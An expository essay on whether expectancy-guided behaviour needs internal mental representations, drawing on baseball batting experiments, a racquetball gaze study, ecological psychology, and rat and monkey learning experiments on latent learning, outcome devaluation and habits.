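# Whether Behaviour Guided by Expectancies Needs Internal Mental Representations

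## The question: what it means to expect the next pitch

In baseball a pitcher throws a hard ball from 60.5 feet (about 18.4 metres) away, and a batter tries to hit it as it crosses home plate, the flat base he stands beside. Pitchers vary the speed, spin and placement of their throws and try to hide what is coming. A batter who has just seen three fastballs is likely to be readier for a fourth than for a slow, dipping curveball, and his swing can show it. Psychologists call that readiness an expectancy, but they disagree about what it is. Many hold that the batter has a mental representation of the coming pitch, an estimate in his head that guides the swing. Others hold that a practised batter's relation to his surroundings can guide the swing without any inner estimate. The same disagreement applies to reaching for a cup, driving and catching, but it is unusually sharp in batting because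 the batter has almost no time to watch the pitch before he must act.

### The time a batter has

A major-league pitch can reach 105 miles per hour, and *Bayesball* (Brantley and Körding, 2024) puts the time from release to arrival at roughly 400 milliseconds. It allows about 100 milliseconds for seeing the ball and 150 for swinging the bat, which leaves 150 or a little more for the decision. Drawing on earlier measurements, *Acceptable range of timing error at bat-ball impact in baseball* (Nakashima, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2025) gives 400 to 600 milliseconds for the flight, 130 to 280 for the forward swing, and another 150 to 250 between the decision to swing and when the bat starts forward.

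With the quickest figures, delay and swing together take 280 milliseconds, so a batter facing a 400-millisecond pitch can watch it for 120 milliseconds before he has to decide. With the midpoints, they take 405 milliseconds, slightly longer than the whole flight. With the slowest figures, he would have to decide 130 milliseconds before the ball leaves the pitcher's hand. The ranges come from different studies and different players, so a batter with a long delay need not also have a slow swing, and a slower pitch gives him up to 200 milliseconds more. Even so, he has to decide after seeing the ball only briefly.

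The measurements support the claim that a batter's readiness at the moment of release makes a difference, because he has so little time afterwards to build it up. That claim is enough here, though popular accounts sometimes go further. The Association for Psychological Science's *Going, Going, Gone! The Psychology of Baseball* claims that a swing takes longer than the pitch, so the batter must start swinging before release. The measurements do not support that, since even the longest forward swing in the range is well short of 400 milliseconds.

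He also has very little room for error. Nakashima and colleagues recorded 145 swings by 29 college batters and 18 pitches by 10 college pitchers, superimposed every swing on every pitch by computer, and calculated how long the ball stayed where the bat's sweet spot (the small area that gives solid contact) could meet it. The average was 9.36 milliseconds, and the time ranged from about 2.5 to 30 milliseconds depending on the path of the swing. These batters were swinging at air in a laboratory, so the figures describe the geometry of the task and are weak evidence of how well anyone performs it. The fastballs in the study averaged 37.1 metres per second and the curveballs 28.8, so a curveball reaches the plate well over 100 milliseconds later. A batter who times his swing for the fastball, gets the curveball and fails to correct will be early by more than ten times the average margin.

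Being ready for the right pitch helps a batter, and there is evidence that recent pitches affect how ready a batter is. Gray (2002), in *Behavior of College Baseball Players in a Virtual Batting Task*, found that the previous three pitches affected the accuracy of the swing. *Markov at the Bat*, a simulated batting experiment with six experienced college players, reported that prior expectations affected its timing. But in major-league records, Brantley and Körding found no influence of the location of the two previous pitches on how far batters missed their ideal contact point.

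### Three questions that look like one

"He was expecting a fastball" can mean that the batter's behaviour depended on past events, that a state inside him mediated that dependence, or that this state represented the coming pitch. People move from one claim to the next without noticing, and much of the dispute is about whether they are justified in doing so. Four terms help to distinguish the claims.

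An *expectancy* is a learned readiness for a particular coming event, shown by behaviour that changes before the event occurs. A dog that runs to its bowl when it hears the cupboard open, before any food has appeared, has an expectancy in this sense. For the batter, the event is the ball's arrival at the plate, and he starts his swing before that. The definition is deliberately limited to what the dog and the batter do, and leaves open what goes on inside them.

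An *internal state* is any condition inside a system that affects how it responds to the same present input. For example, a new spring and one that somebody once overstretched and bent will come to rest at different lengths under equal weights, because past events changed the metal in the bent one. But the bent spring is not mistaken about anything, and nobody supposes that it has beliefs about the weight.

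A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. For example, the road map stored in a car's navigation system stands for the roads, and the system uses it to give directions. If a flood destroys a bridge that the map still shows, the map is wrong, and the system will still direct drivers across the bridge.

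The *content* of a representation is how the world would have to be for the representation to be accurate. Part of the map's content is that a bridge crosses the river at that point. The spring has a history and a present condition, but no content. Philosophers disagree about how much more a state needs to count as a representation, and these definitions only identify what they disagree about.

Behaviour can depend on the past without any internal record of it, because past events also leave marks on the surroundings. A newcomer crossing a field can follow the path earlier walkers wore without knowing anything about them. In baseball, the scoreboard shows the count, the running tally of good and bad pitches to the current batter. A batter who had forgotten every pitch so far could still read the count and change his approach. Gray found that the count affected accuracy too, so an effect of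 past events on a swing is not by itself evidence of memory.

The speed of earlier pitches is harder to explain that way. The flight of one ball doesn't show how fast the previous one was, so if the earlier speed affects the swing when no display repeats it, it is natural to conclude that something in the batter has changed. Ecological psychologists can accept this. *Why don't more people talk about ecological psychology?*, an introductory essay by a self-described non-expert, says that they treat such effects as hysteresis, meaning that a system's present response depends on what has happened to it before. The essay compares these effects to the behaviour of shape-memory alloys, which would make the batter more like the spring than the navigation system.

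It takes a further argument to show that an internal state is a representation, and ordinary scientific language tends to obscure this. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no brain, moves and feeds through a network of tubes. Tubes close to food grow thicker, others shrink, and the altered network affects what the organism does when it meets food in the same direction again. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, describes this as a physical memory "encoding the location of a food source". The thickened tube is plainly an internal state shaped by past events. It is a separate question whether the tube encodes a location in a sense that would make it wrong if somebody took the food away. One could explain the whole process in terms of softened walls and flowing fluid without mentioning where the food is.

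The same doubt arises about the batter. Suppose three fastballs prime his muscles and nerves to start the swing early, and he then swings too soon at a curveball. We could say that he mistook the curveball for a fastball, or just that he was in a condition that produces early swings, as the bent spring is in a condition that produces a longer stretch. The early swing fits both descriptions. Someone who prefers the second can accept that the earlier pitches have affected the batter's nervous system but deny that anything in it represents the next one.

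### Two ways of explaining skilled action

Cognitive psychology explains skilled action by inner models. The performer uses past experience to estimate what will happen and acts on the estimate, which in batting is called *model-based control*. According to the Society for American Baseball Research's *Do Baseball Batters Keep Their Eye on the Ball?*, the batter's brain stores a plan for the swing, built on an internal model of how thrown balls travel, and modifies it according to what he sees of the pitch. Brantley and Körding give a mathematical version. Before release the batter has a *prior*, a spread of probabilities over where the ball may end up. Once the ball is in flight, he combines the prior with what he sees, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Gredin, Bishop and colleagues (2020) propose a similar framework for sport in general in *The use of contextual priors and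 kinematic information during anticipation in sport*. Researchers outside sport use much the same vocabulary. *Emergence of spontaneous anticipatory hand movements in a probabilistic environment*, for example, describes anticipation, at its most basic, as the nervous system's capacity for "modelling" future events from past experience.

Ecological psychology began with the American psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson, who wanted to explain perception and perceptual learning. According to Segundo-Ortin and Raja, in *Ecological Psychology*, the Gibsons rejected both unconscious inferences and mental representations as ways to connect stimulus and response, and proposed that stimulation is rich enough to support perception and the control of action without them. Their approach relies on ecological information and affordances. *Ecological information* consists of patterns in light, sound or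 touch that vary lawfully with events in the surroundings and that a moving perceiver can pick up. The image of an approaching ball, for example, expands as the ball gets nearer. An *affordance* is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a particular organism, so a knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. In *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (1981), Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defended James Gibson's claim that laws relate organisms to affordances. The approach still allows that people act with the future in mind. *Lecture 26* (2026), a commentary on Turvey's later lectures, calls this a key part of behaviour and points out that people move to intercept things long before they are near. It rejects prediction as the explanation because it holds that prediction involves representation.

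### Within one pitch and across pitches

Both camps talk about anticipation, and the word covers two spans of time that make quite different demands on an explanation.

Anticipation *within an event* concerns something already under way, such as where a pitch is going and when it will arrive. The pitcher's arm is moving or the ball is in the air, and the light reaching the batter's eye depends on that movement. The early part of the ball's flight is physically linked to the rest. Saijo, Fukuda and Kashino (2025), in *The temporal structure of multiple visuomotor processes in baseball batting*, studied this kind of anticipation in 23 players from a professional Japanese team. Their virtual-reality system presented 30 pitches in random order with no count or game situation, and in 10 of them the ball vanished 150 milliseconds after release. Batters still timed the start of their swing to the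 speed of the vanished pitches, but they were worse at steering the bat to the right place. Because the order was random, they could not predict a pitch from the ones before it, so differences in timing between fast and slow pitches had to come from the pitch in front of them.

Anticipation *across events* concerns something that has not begun, such as the next pitch. No light from that pitch is available yet, so the batter has only the sequence of earlier pitches, the count, and what he knows of the pitcher's habits. These make some pitches more probable than others, but only weakly, since the pitcher chooses the sequence partly to defeat him. *Using PITCHf/x to model the dependence of strikeout rate on the predictability*, a study of nearly three million major-league pitches, measured how closely consecutive pitches resemble each other in location, speed and movement. The average correlations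 between one pitch and the next lay between about 0.05 and 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. A correlation of 0.1 means that the last pitch accounts for about one per cent of the variation in the next. Some pitchers are much more predictable (Bartolo Colon reached 0.52 for speed in 2013), and patterns involving the count or the type of pitch may be stronger than these simple correlations show.

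Cañal-Bruland and Mann (2015), in *Time to broaden the scope of research on anticipatory behavior*, draw a related distinction in sport between information in an opponent's movements and contextual information, such as the score, earlier outcomes and the opponent's preferences. They criticise the field for concentrating on movement, since performers usually pick up the context well before the movement reveals anything. Their distinction differs slightly from the one between the two spans, because they also count an opponent's position on a squash court as context, and a player can see that at the moment of acting. In an at-bat the two spans overlap, which is why Gray and Cañal-Bruland, in *Integrating visual trajectory and probabilistic information in baseball batting*, varied both the probability of each pitch type and how much of the flight the batter could see.

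The distinction matters because an explanation that works for one span may not work for the other. Even if a fielder can run to a falling ball by responding to its changing image, a batter may not be able to prepare for a curveball that way before the pitcher has moved. Likewise, a batter's use of past pitches does not show that he needs an inner model to follow the ball in flight.

Some cues do not fit neatly on either side. In a play-off game in October 2019, Brantley and Körding recount, the Tampa Bay pitcher Tyler Glasnow was reportedly giving away his pitches by holding his glove level with his neck before a fastball and lower, around the logo on his jersey, before a curveball. The glove was in plain view, so a batter who used it was responding to something present. But Glasnow's habit, rather than any law of motion, connected the glove's height with the ball's spin, so a batter could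 use the cue only if he had learned it from earlier pitches or somebody had told him.

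## What experiments on hitters show about expectancy

To test whether past pitches prepare a batter for the next one, an experimenter has to control the pitches more precisely than a live pitcher can. Rob Gray, a psychologist at Arizona State University, used a batting simulation that he describes as a "purposefully simplified" video game, according to the Association for Psychological Science. He measured how far experienced college players' swings were off in space and in time. He wanted to know whether they judge a pitch's height from its speed, whether they start a swing of constant duration at a fixed time before contact, whether they use the direction of the ball's rotation, and whether recent pitches and the count influence them.

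The duration of the swing generally varied, which counts against the idea that a batter has one stock swing and only has to time its release. Rotation cues improved performance, and more expert players used different strategies from less expert ones. Players timed their swings more accurately than they placed them, and variation in pitch speed led to predictable spatial errors. A slower ball drops further because it has longer to fall. Ignoring air resistance and spin, a ball thrown horizontally at 85 miles per hour drops about 3.8 feet on its way to the plate, and one thrown at 75 drops about 4.9. A batter who is ready for the faster pitch and gets the slower one will therefore swing about a foot too high.

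The same reasoning may explain why batters often insist that some fastballs rise on the way to the plate, which gravity and the height of the pitcher's mound make impossible. Mike McBeath, also of Arizona State, suggested that these batters had judged the pitch to be slower than it was and so expected it to fall further. Because they cannot follow the ball all the way to the plate, it seems to have jumped over the bat.

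Gray's players hit very badly when they could not narrow down the speed of the pitch. The Association for Psychological Science reports that they batted about .030, or three hits in a hundred attempts, when speeds varied at random between about 70 and 80 miles per hour. With only two possible speeds, 75 and 85, the average rose to .120. Both sets of pitches spanned ten miles per hour, so the number of possible speeds seems to have mattered more than the range.

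That improvement doesn't show that the players remembered anything, because telling two speeds apart is easier than judging one from a continuous range, even if the batter treats each pitch separately. The effect of the previous three pitches is better evidence of expectancy. *Using PITCHf/x to model the dependence of strikeout rate on the predictability* summarises Gray's two 2002 studies as showing that errors in both space and time depend on the speed of the preceding pitches, and grow when the speed changes. Recent events also affect response times outside baseball, even when people only have to detect a stimulus or choose between two buttons.

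### A batter with two states

*Markov at the Bat*, the other of Gray's 2002 studies, models this kind of dependence. In a Markov model, a system is always in one of several states, and its chance of moving to another depends only on its present state. Gray's model has two states of expectancy, and the batter switches between them according to simple transition rules. When pitches come at two speeds, the states can naturally be understood as readiness for a fast pitch and readiness for a slow one. Gray used the model to predict how the sequence of pitches and the count would affect batting.

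An example with invented rules and probabilities, not Gray's, shows how such a model works. A pitch of the expected speed does not change the batter's state, and a pitch of the other speed has a 50 per cent chance of switching it. He is equally likely to start in either state. The pitches travel at 85 or 75 miles per hour, so they arrive after about 485 or 550 milliseconds, assuming they cover the full 60.5 feet without air resistance. The batter times his swing perfectly for the speed he is ready for and makes no correction once the ball is in flight. If he is ready for the wrong speed, he swings about 65 milliseconds early or late.

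| Pitch | Speed | Chance that he is ready for a fast pitch | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 50% | 32 ms late |
| 2 | Fast | 75% | 16 ms late |
| 3 | Fast | 87.5% | 8 ms late |
| 4 | Slow | 94% | 61 ms early |
| 5 | Fast | 47% | 34 ms late |

The batter's timing improves with each fastball, then gets much worse when the slow pitch comes. Had the same slow pitch followed three other slow pitches, his average error would have been only 4 milliseconds. The slow pitch also leaves him less ready for the fastball that follows it. The batter does this without keeping a list of past pitches, because his present state contains all the effects of the sequence.

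The 61 milliseconds is an average over many such at-bats. In the model, the batter is 65 milliseconds early fifteen times in sixteen and on time otherwise. A batter with no separate states, whose readiness slides gradually towards the speeds he has just seen, could have the same average by being 61 milliseconds early every time. To tell the two batters apart, we would need to look at how timing varies from swing to swing.

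Real batters also correct themselves, so the invented figures are much too large for them. Natural History's *Battered Expectations* cites research by Bahill in which professionals estimated the ball's arrival to within 5 milliseconds. *Does the combination of different pitches and the absence of pitch type*, a report on swing timing, cites evidence that skilled players can recognise the type of pitch from the first 80 milliseconds of its flight. Professionals tested by Saijo and colleagues could time their swings from the first 150 milliseconds alone, although losing sight of the ball made them worse at deciding whether to swing. The report on swing timing also notes that a heavy bat is hard to correct once it is moving. An expectancy that makes a batter start too early can therefore still prevent a hit, even if he recognises the pitch soon afterwards.

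The direction of the switching rule is also an assumption. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, describe people becoming less inclined to expect an outcome after it has repeated several times, like a gambler after a run of reds at roulette. A batter who thinks a slow pitch is due would get readier for one with each fastball. If we reverse the invented rule to match, the slow pitch after three fastballs produces an average error of 4 milliseconds instead of 61. A two-state model can accommodate either pattern, so we need data to choose between them. Gray's data favour the version in which batters get readier for what they have just seen. The study of nearly three million major-league pitches fits this too, since more similar consecutive pitches went with fewer strikeouts, though pitchers who repeat themselves may differ from other pitchers in many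 ways.

Gray's own model fit the performance of the six college players well, and its estimated parameters were highly correlated with the level at which they played. Because playing level was outside the simulation, this correlation makes the model more than a redescription of the averages. But the correlation is based on only six players, and the good fit shows that two states are enough to describe these swings, not that they are needed.

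Some batters may hardly switch at all. Players talk of "sitting on a fastball", which means always preparing for the fast pitch, because a batter who prepares for a slow one will start too late if a fastball comes. *sitting on a fastball* (2015) tested the idea with highly talented batters who faced fastballs and change-ups (slower pitches) in random order. When they missed a change-up, they had started moving too soon, in a pattern very similar to the one they used for fastballs. In the invented model's terms, they had stayed in the fast state whatever the previous pitch was. But a batter who starts too early is likely to miss a change-up, so missed change-ups alone can't show how often he sits on the fastball. Swing-timing data from the major leagues may settle that. fancystats points out in *How much do MLB hitters sit on the fastball?* that new measurements on the statistics site Baseball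 Savant make it possible to check whether hitters time their swings for the fastball.

### Combining what is likely with what is visible

Gray and Cañal-Bruland studied how batters combine the odds of each pitch with what they see. One experiment used fastballs and curveballs, and a second added a change-up. The chance of a fastball was 50, 65 or 80 per cent, according to Gredin and colleagues, and the experimenters told the batters about the pitcher's tendencies. The ball disappeared 50, 100 or 150 milliseconds after release.

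Batters did best when a fastball was 80 per cent likely and they could see the ball for longest. The probability of the pitch affected their performance more when the ball vanished early than when it vanished late, and it altered their movements earlier in the swing. So the batters relied more on probability when they could see less, and they could start to use it before they had learned much from the ball's flight.

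Bayesian accounts explain this with an average weighted by reliability. The prior supplies one estimate and the early flight a second, each with some spread around it. If both spreads follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the best combined estimate is

combined estimate = *w* × prior estimate + (1 − *w*) × visual estimate

where *w* is the reliability of the prior divided by the sum of the two reliabilities, and reliability means one over the square of the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread).

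Suppose that a batter expects the pitch to cross the plate 90 centimetres above the ground, with a standard deviation of 20, while the visual estimate from the ball's early flight is 60 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10. The reliabilities (inverse variances) are 1/400 and 1/100, so the visual estimate gets four-fifths of the weight and the combined estimate is 66 centimetres. If the ball disappears from view early and the standard deviation of the visual estimate doubles to 20, the two get equal weight and the combined estimate rises to 75. If the visual standard deviation stays at 10 but the pitcher has revealed the pitch, so that the standard deviation of the expectation shrinks from 20 to 5, the expectation gets four-fifths of the weight and the batter should aim at 84.

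Gray and Cañal-Bruland's result fits the pattern this formula predicts, but many simpler mechanisms would produce the same pattern. If a batter prepares a default swing and adjusts it as he sees more of the ball, then he will keep more of the default when the ball disappears early, without having to estimate how reliable anything is. A stricter test would measure how reliable each source is for a given batter and check whether the weights match.

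In a 2022 preprint, Brantley and Körding tested the weighting idea on more than a million pitches from professional games. They reasoned that a batter should rely on his prior when the pitcher has "tipped" the pitch, as Glasnow reportedly did with his glove. With a very unpredictable pitch such as the knuckleball, which wobbles in flight, the prior is little help and he should rely on what he sees. They found both effects in the heights at which batters swung.

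Evidence from professional games avoids the worry that a video game is too unlike baseball, but it lacks experimental control. Nobody assigned batters at random to games with tipped pitches, and the records do not show what each batter had noticed. The knuckleball prediction also depends on an assumption about vision. A ball that wobbles late in its flight makes both the early view and the prior less reliable, so the formula gives the view more weight only if the prior loses more reliability.

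Experiments in other sports show that a wrong expectancy can make performance worse. A general benefit such as better concentration would help a player with every ball, whereas readiness for a particular ball ought to help when that ball comes and hurt when another does. Gredin and colleagues review several experiments that found this second pattern. Expert handball goalkeepers who picked up a penalty taker's habits during training, without being told about them, became more accurate when he followed the habit and less accurate when he broke it. In another of Gray's simulations, from 2015, expert batters improved at once when they were told a pitcher's tendencies, but the same information made them do worse against a new pitcher with different tendencies.

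The review also covers cricket batters who rated the sources of information they relied on as a bowler approached. They reported relying mostly on context early in the run-up, and on the bowler's movements and the flight of the ball near release. But in an anticipation task that compared experts with novices, neither group relied heavily on prior beliefs about the path of the ball, although the experts gave those beliefs less weight as later and more precise cues appeared.

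### Where people look before the ball appears

Once a ball is in the air, it is hard to separate what a player expected from what he saw. A virtual-reality experiment published in 2023 avoided this problem by measuring where people looked before the ball appeared. Forty-one students and staff at a British university played a simplified form of racquetball, a game in which players use a short racquet to hit a ball off the wall of an indoor court. Each ball came out of the front wall at one of two places, left or right, and reached the player 350 to 400 milliseconds later. Three tones announced each ball, which then appeared after a random delay of up to five seconds.

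Each player went through five conditions in which the chances of left and right were 90/10, 70/30, 50/50, 30/70 and 10/90. Nobody told the players the odds. The experimenters recorded where each player was looking when the tones ended, and averaged gaze direction over the whole period before the ball appeared. They left the first ten balls of each condition out of these comparisons to give the players time to learn.

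Players' gaze shifted towards the side the ball was more likely to come from, which is an expectancy in the plainest sense. But the shift was small. The odds accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in gaze at the end of the tones and 6 per cent in average gaze, and gaze did not differ reliably between some neighbouring conditions. The players also tended to look left whatever the odds, probably because most of them had to play a backhand on that side, which is harder.

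The experimenters then asked what kind of estimate the gaze reflected. If the left position is −1, the right position is +1, and 70 per cent of balls come from the left, a player who minimises the average squared error looks at the weighted average, −0.4, even though no ball appears there. A player who makes a *best guess* looks at −1, the likelier position. If the share of balls from the left rises to 90 per cent, the averaging player's gaze should move to −0.8, while the guesser's should stay at −1.

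The experimenters had predicted averaging, which earlier research had found in the grip people use to lift objects of uncertain weight, but the players did not do this. On the right, gaze was more extreme at 90 per cent than at 70, as averaging implies, but on the left it was not. At the end of the tones, most players were looking at one of the two places or at the centre, rather than at an intermediate point that matched the odds. Many said afterwards that they had deliberately looked at the middle and tracked the ball from the corner of the eye. This is a sensible way to try to hit the ball, but it makes gaze an imperfect guide to what a player expects.

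The experimenters compared five learning models to study how gaze changed from one ball to the next. The simplest was the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of associative learning. It stores one value and, after each event, moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards what happened. If left counts as 1, the stored value is 0.5 and the fraction is one-fifth, then one ball from the left raises the value to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.68. A related associative model adjusts the fraction according to recent errors. The other three models are Bayesian and track both an estimate and its uncertainty. They learn quickly when the uncertainty is high and more slowly as it falls.

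The data supported the simplest Bayesian model most strongly, by a factor of about 93 over Rescorla–Wagner and more than 1,100 over the other associative model. Its advantage over the more elaborate Bayesian models, which also track how changeable the odds are, was much smaller, at 2.6 and 4.9. The simplest model is in effect a *Kalman filter*, an established method of estimating something from noisy measurements. When the noise stays constant, a Kalman filter's learning rate settles at a fixed value, and from then on the filter behaves just like Rescorla–Wagner. The two differ mainly in the early trials, so the factor of 93 is evidence about how people adjust their speed of learning, and much less about whether they have a rich mental model of the court.

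### Whether the result counts against direct perception

The racquetball experimenters presented their study as a way to decide between Bayesian models and *direct perception*, the Gibsons' view that people perceive and act without an inner model. They accepted that a direct link between visual information and movement might produce eye movements that look predictive. But they argued that if gaze closely followed people's uncertainty about where the ball would appear, that would favour an inner probabilistic model.

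The results only partly meet that standard. In the direct test, gaze did not wander more when the odds were less certain. Gaze did wander more when the fitted Bayesian model put a player's own uncertainty higher, but that analysis was exploratory, and its measure of uncertainty came from the model whose reality is in dispute. Pupil responses were also mixed. Compared with balls at even odds, players' pupils widened more for balls from the unlikely side, as they would if the players were surprised, but also for balls that had a 90 per cent chance. The experimenters suggest that the players had too few trials to learn firmly what was normal, or that after a run on one side they began to expect the other.

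The experiment counts against a narrow version of direct perception, in which only the light from the approaching ball guides a player. On that view, he has nothing to guide his gaze before the ball appears, so the odds should not affect it. They did, and since the court looked the same in every condition, the earlier balls must have changed the players in some way. A broader ecological account can treat that change as hysteresis.

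The match between average gaze and the odds also doesn't require players to estimate the odds. If 70 per cent of balls came from the left, a player who always looked where the last ball came from would look left about 70 per cent of the time. His gaze would average −0.4, exactly where the error-minimising player would look, even though he remembered only the side of the last ball. Real players were probably not doing this, because the Rescorla–Wagner model becomes the same rule when its learning fraction is 1, and that model fitted poorly. The evidence against such a rule came from the changes from ball to ball and could not have come from the averages.

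The players' expectancies also had no measurable effect on their success at hitting the ball. Their success depended heavily on which side the ball came from, but not detectably on how far their eyes were from its starting point. The difference between forehand and backhand may have hidden a benefit of expectancy. Even so, showing that people look ahead does not show that looking ahead guides the stroke, and ecological psychologists are most concerned to explain how the stroke is controlled. According to SABR, Gray himself later challenged the view that batting depends entirely on an internal model.

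The model comparisons have a more general limit that better data of the same kind would not remove. Every candidate had an internal variable that carried information forward from the past. Gray's model has an expectancy state, the Bayesian formula has a prior, Rescorla–Wagner has a stored value, and the Kalman filter has an estimate and its uncertainty. Comparing them can show that people learn faster when they are less certain, but it can't show that an account without such variables would fail, because none was tested. To test one, ecological psychologists would have to specify it precisely enough to predict, ball by ball, where a player will look before there is anything to see.

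## The case for an inner expectancy

The models of batters and racquetball players all included an inner variable by assumption. Experiments on animals come closer to showing that one is needed, because the psychologists who ran them were arguing against a theory that did without expectancies. That theory came from *behaviourism*, a school of American psychology which held that psychologists should study observable behaviour rather than reports of inner experience. Many behaviourists thought that animals learn only connections between stimuli and responses. On this view, when a hungry rat presses a lever and food arrives, the food strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rat presses more readily next time without having learned anything about the food.

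Edward Tolman of Berkeley was a behaviourist too, but he thought that animals learn what leads to what. In his account, the rat presses because it has learned that pressing leads to food, and it wants food. Ormrod (2008) describes the difference as one of order. The expectation of a reward affects the response that comes after it, instead of the reward affecting the response that came before. As Delmore (2025) recounts in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Tolman's chief opponent, Clark Hull of Yale, compared the brain to an automatic switchboard that routes impulses to the muscles and glands. Tolman preferred to compare it to a map control room.

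Both theories predict that the rat will keep pressing as long as the food stays the same. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes the food, or its value to the rat, without letting the rat practise the response after the change.

### Swapped food and unrewarded mazes

In *An Experimental Study of Representative Factors in Monkeys* (1928), Otto Tinklepaugh tested whether monkeys expect a particular food. A monkey watched him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then hid the cups behind a screen and, on some trials, replaced the banana with lettuce. On those trials, the monkey went to the correct cup, lifted it, reached for the food and stopped. It usually left the lettuce alone and searched around the cup, and it sometimes shrieked at the people watching. Yet monkeys that had seen him hide lettuce took it readily.

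On a plain stimulus-response account, nothing had gone wrong, since the monkey had made the correct response and found lettuce, which it normally ate. But its behaviour depended on which food it had seen the experimenter hide, although neither food was in view when it lifted the cup. This evidence consists largely of descriptions of a few animals. A critic could also say that seeing the banana had prepared the monkey's mouth and hands in some way that did not suit lettuce. But the critic would then be granting that seeing the banana had an effect specific to bananas, which lasted after the banana was out of sight.

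Tolman and Charles Honzik changed the reward in a different way in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day for 17 days, and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. For the first ten days, the third group's errors fell slowly, like those of the group that never got food. On the twelfth day, after a single rewarded run, it did about as well as the rats that had had food all along.

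If food has to strengthen each correct turn, the rats should have improved gradually from the eleventh day. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. The result is good evidence that rats can learn without a food reward, but weaker evidence about what they learned. Perhaps repetition alone had built up stimulus-response connections, and the food merely gave the rats a motive to hurry. But then we would need to explain why repetition had not strengthened the wrong turns as well.

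Some of Tolman's other results have simpler explanations. In the "sun-burst" experiment of 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food and then faced a fan of straight paths. Some chose the path that led to where the food had been. Delmore points out that a lamp shone mainly on the goal in both training and test, so a rat could have chosen that path by heading for the light. The result therefore does not prove that the rats had stored a map of the space, though commentators often cite it as proof.

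### Poisoning the food away from the lever

A later kind of experiment, *outcome devaluation*, gives the animal no such cue. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then made the rats averse to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. This was the lever food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, they tested the rats in *extinction*, where pressing no longer produced food. The rats averse to the lever food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

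The design rules out several simple explanations. Stimulus-response theory predicts that rats will learn to press less if pressing brings food they now dislike, but no food arrived during the test. The control rats had also become averse to a food from the experiment, so a general upset cannot explain the difference between the groups. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, but in the other the foods alternated within each session, so those rats could not have associated one food with pressing days and the other with days off. Further tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were similarly strong.

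A plain stimulus-response theory cannot explain the result. Both groups had practised pressing in the same way for the same reward, so the connection between lever and pressing should have been equally strong in both. Their pressing evidently depended on which food it had produced and on what they had since experienced with that food. Later experiments showed the effect in both directions. Thirsty rats learned several responses that produced differently flavoured outcomes. Afterwards, they favoured a response if the experimenters had since paired its flavour with sugar, and neglected it if they had paired the flavour with illness.

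*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports an experiment that changed the rats' hunger instead of the food. Rats trained while hungry and tested while well fed, again with no pellets given, pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets in a well-fed state beforehand. In Hull's theory hunger multiplies the strength of a habit, so all the well-fed rats should have pressed less straight away. Apparently the rats had to learn by eating that pellets are worth less on a full stomach. Learning that pressing leads to pellets and learning what pellets are worth seem to be separate, and the rats' pressing depended on both.

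Hull could explain some of this. He proposed that an animal approaching food makes small, early versions of its eating movements, such as chewing, and that the sensations from these movements help trigger its next response. He called the movements *fractional anticipatory goal responses*. If illness turned the anticipatory chewing into something like gagging, the sensations that had supported pressing would disappear. But this explains the control group only if the early movements differ from one food to another. Hull's theory can then account for devaluation, but only because it now includes an event inside the rat that occurs before the food and depends on which food is coming. Although this event consists of muscle movements, it already has much of what Tolman wanted.

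### When long practice removes the effect

Christopher Adams found in 1982 that the effect of devaluation can disappear with practice. Rats that had pressed the lever many more times before the food made them ill kept pressing in the test much as they had earlier. Psychologists now call behaviour *goal-directed* if it changes when its outcome loses value, and a *habit* if it does not. Habits in this sense are what the stimulus-response theorists described, so their theory may be right about well-practised behaviour but wrong about the rest.

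Overtraining may not have this effect as reliably as textbook accounts suggest. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a long series of successful replications, but López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a contrary study from 2002. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies have found that actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, including a classic study in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol. Letting them have alcohol beforehand still reduced their pressing after 50 training sessions, and again after at least 100, though individual rats varied.

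Sensitivity also does not always decline steadily. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then gave the 16-day group another 15 days and tested it again. Sensitivity appeared in the middle of training but not early or late. Other features of the task matter too. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that when each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage, rats were sensitive after one session and lost that sensitivity within a few more. A conspicuous signal for each response may therefore make rats insensitive sooner than repetition does, if repetition does so at all.

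The evidence from people is worse. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show the effect of overtraining. People pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days did not. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation* that three later studies failed to replicate this result. One of the three, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, includes "Five Failures" in its full title. Two of the teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day.

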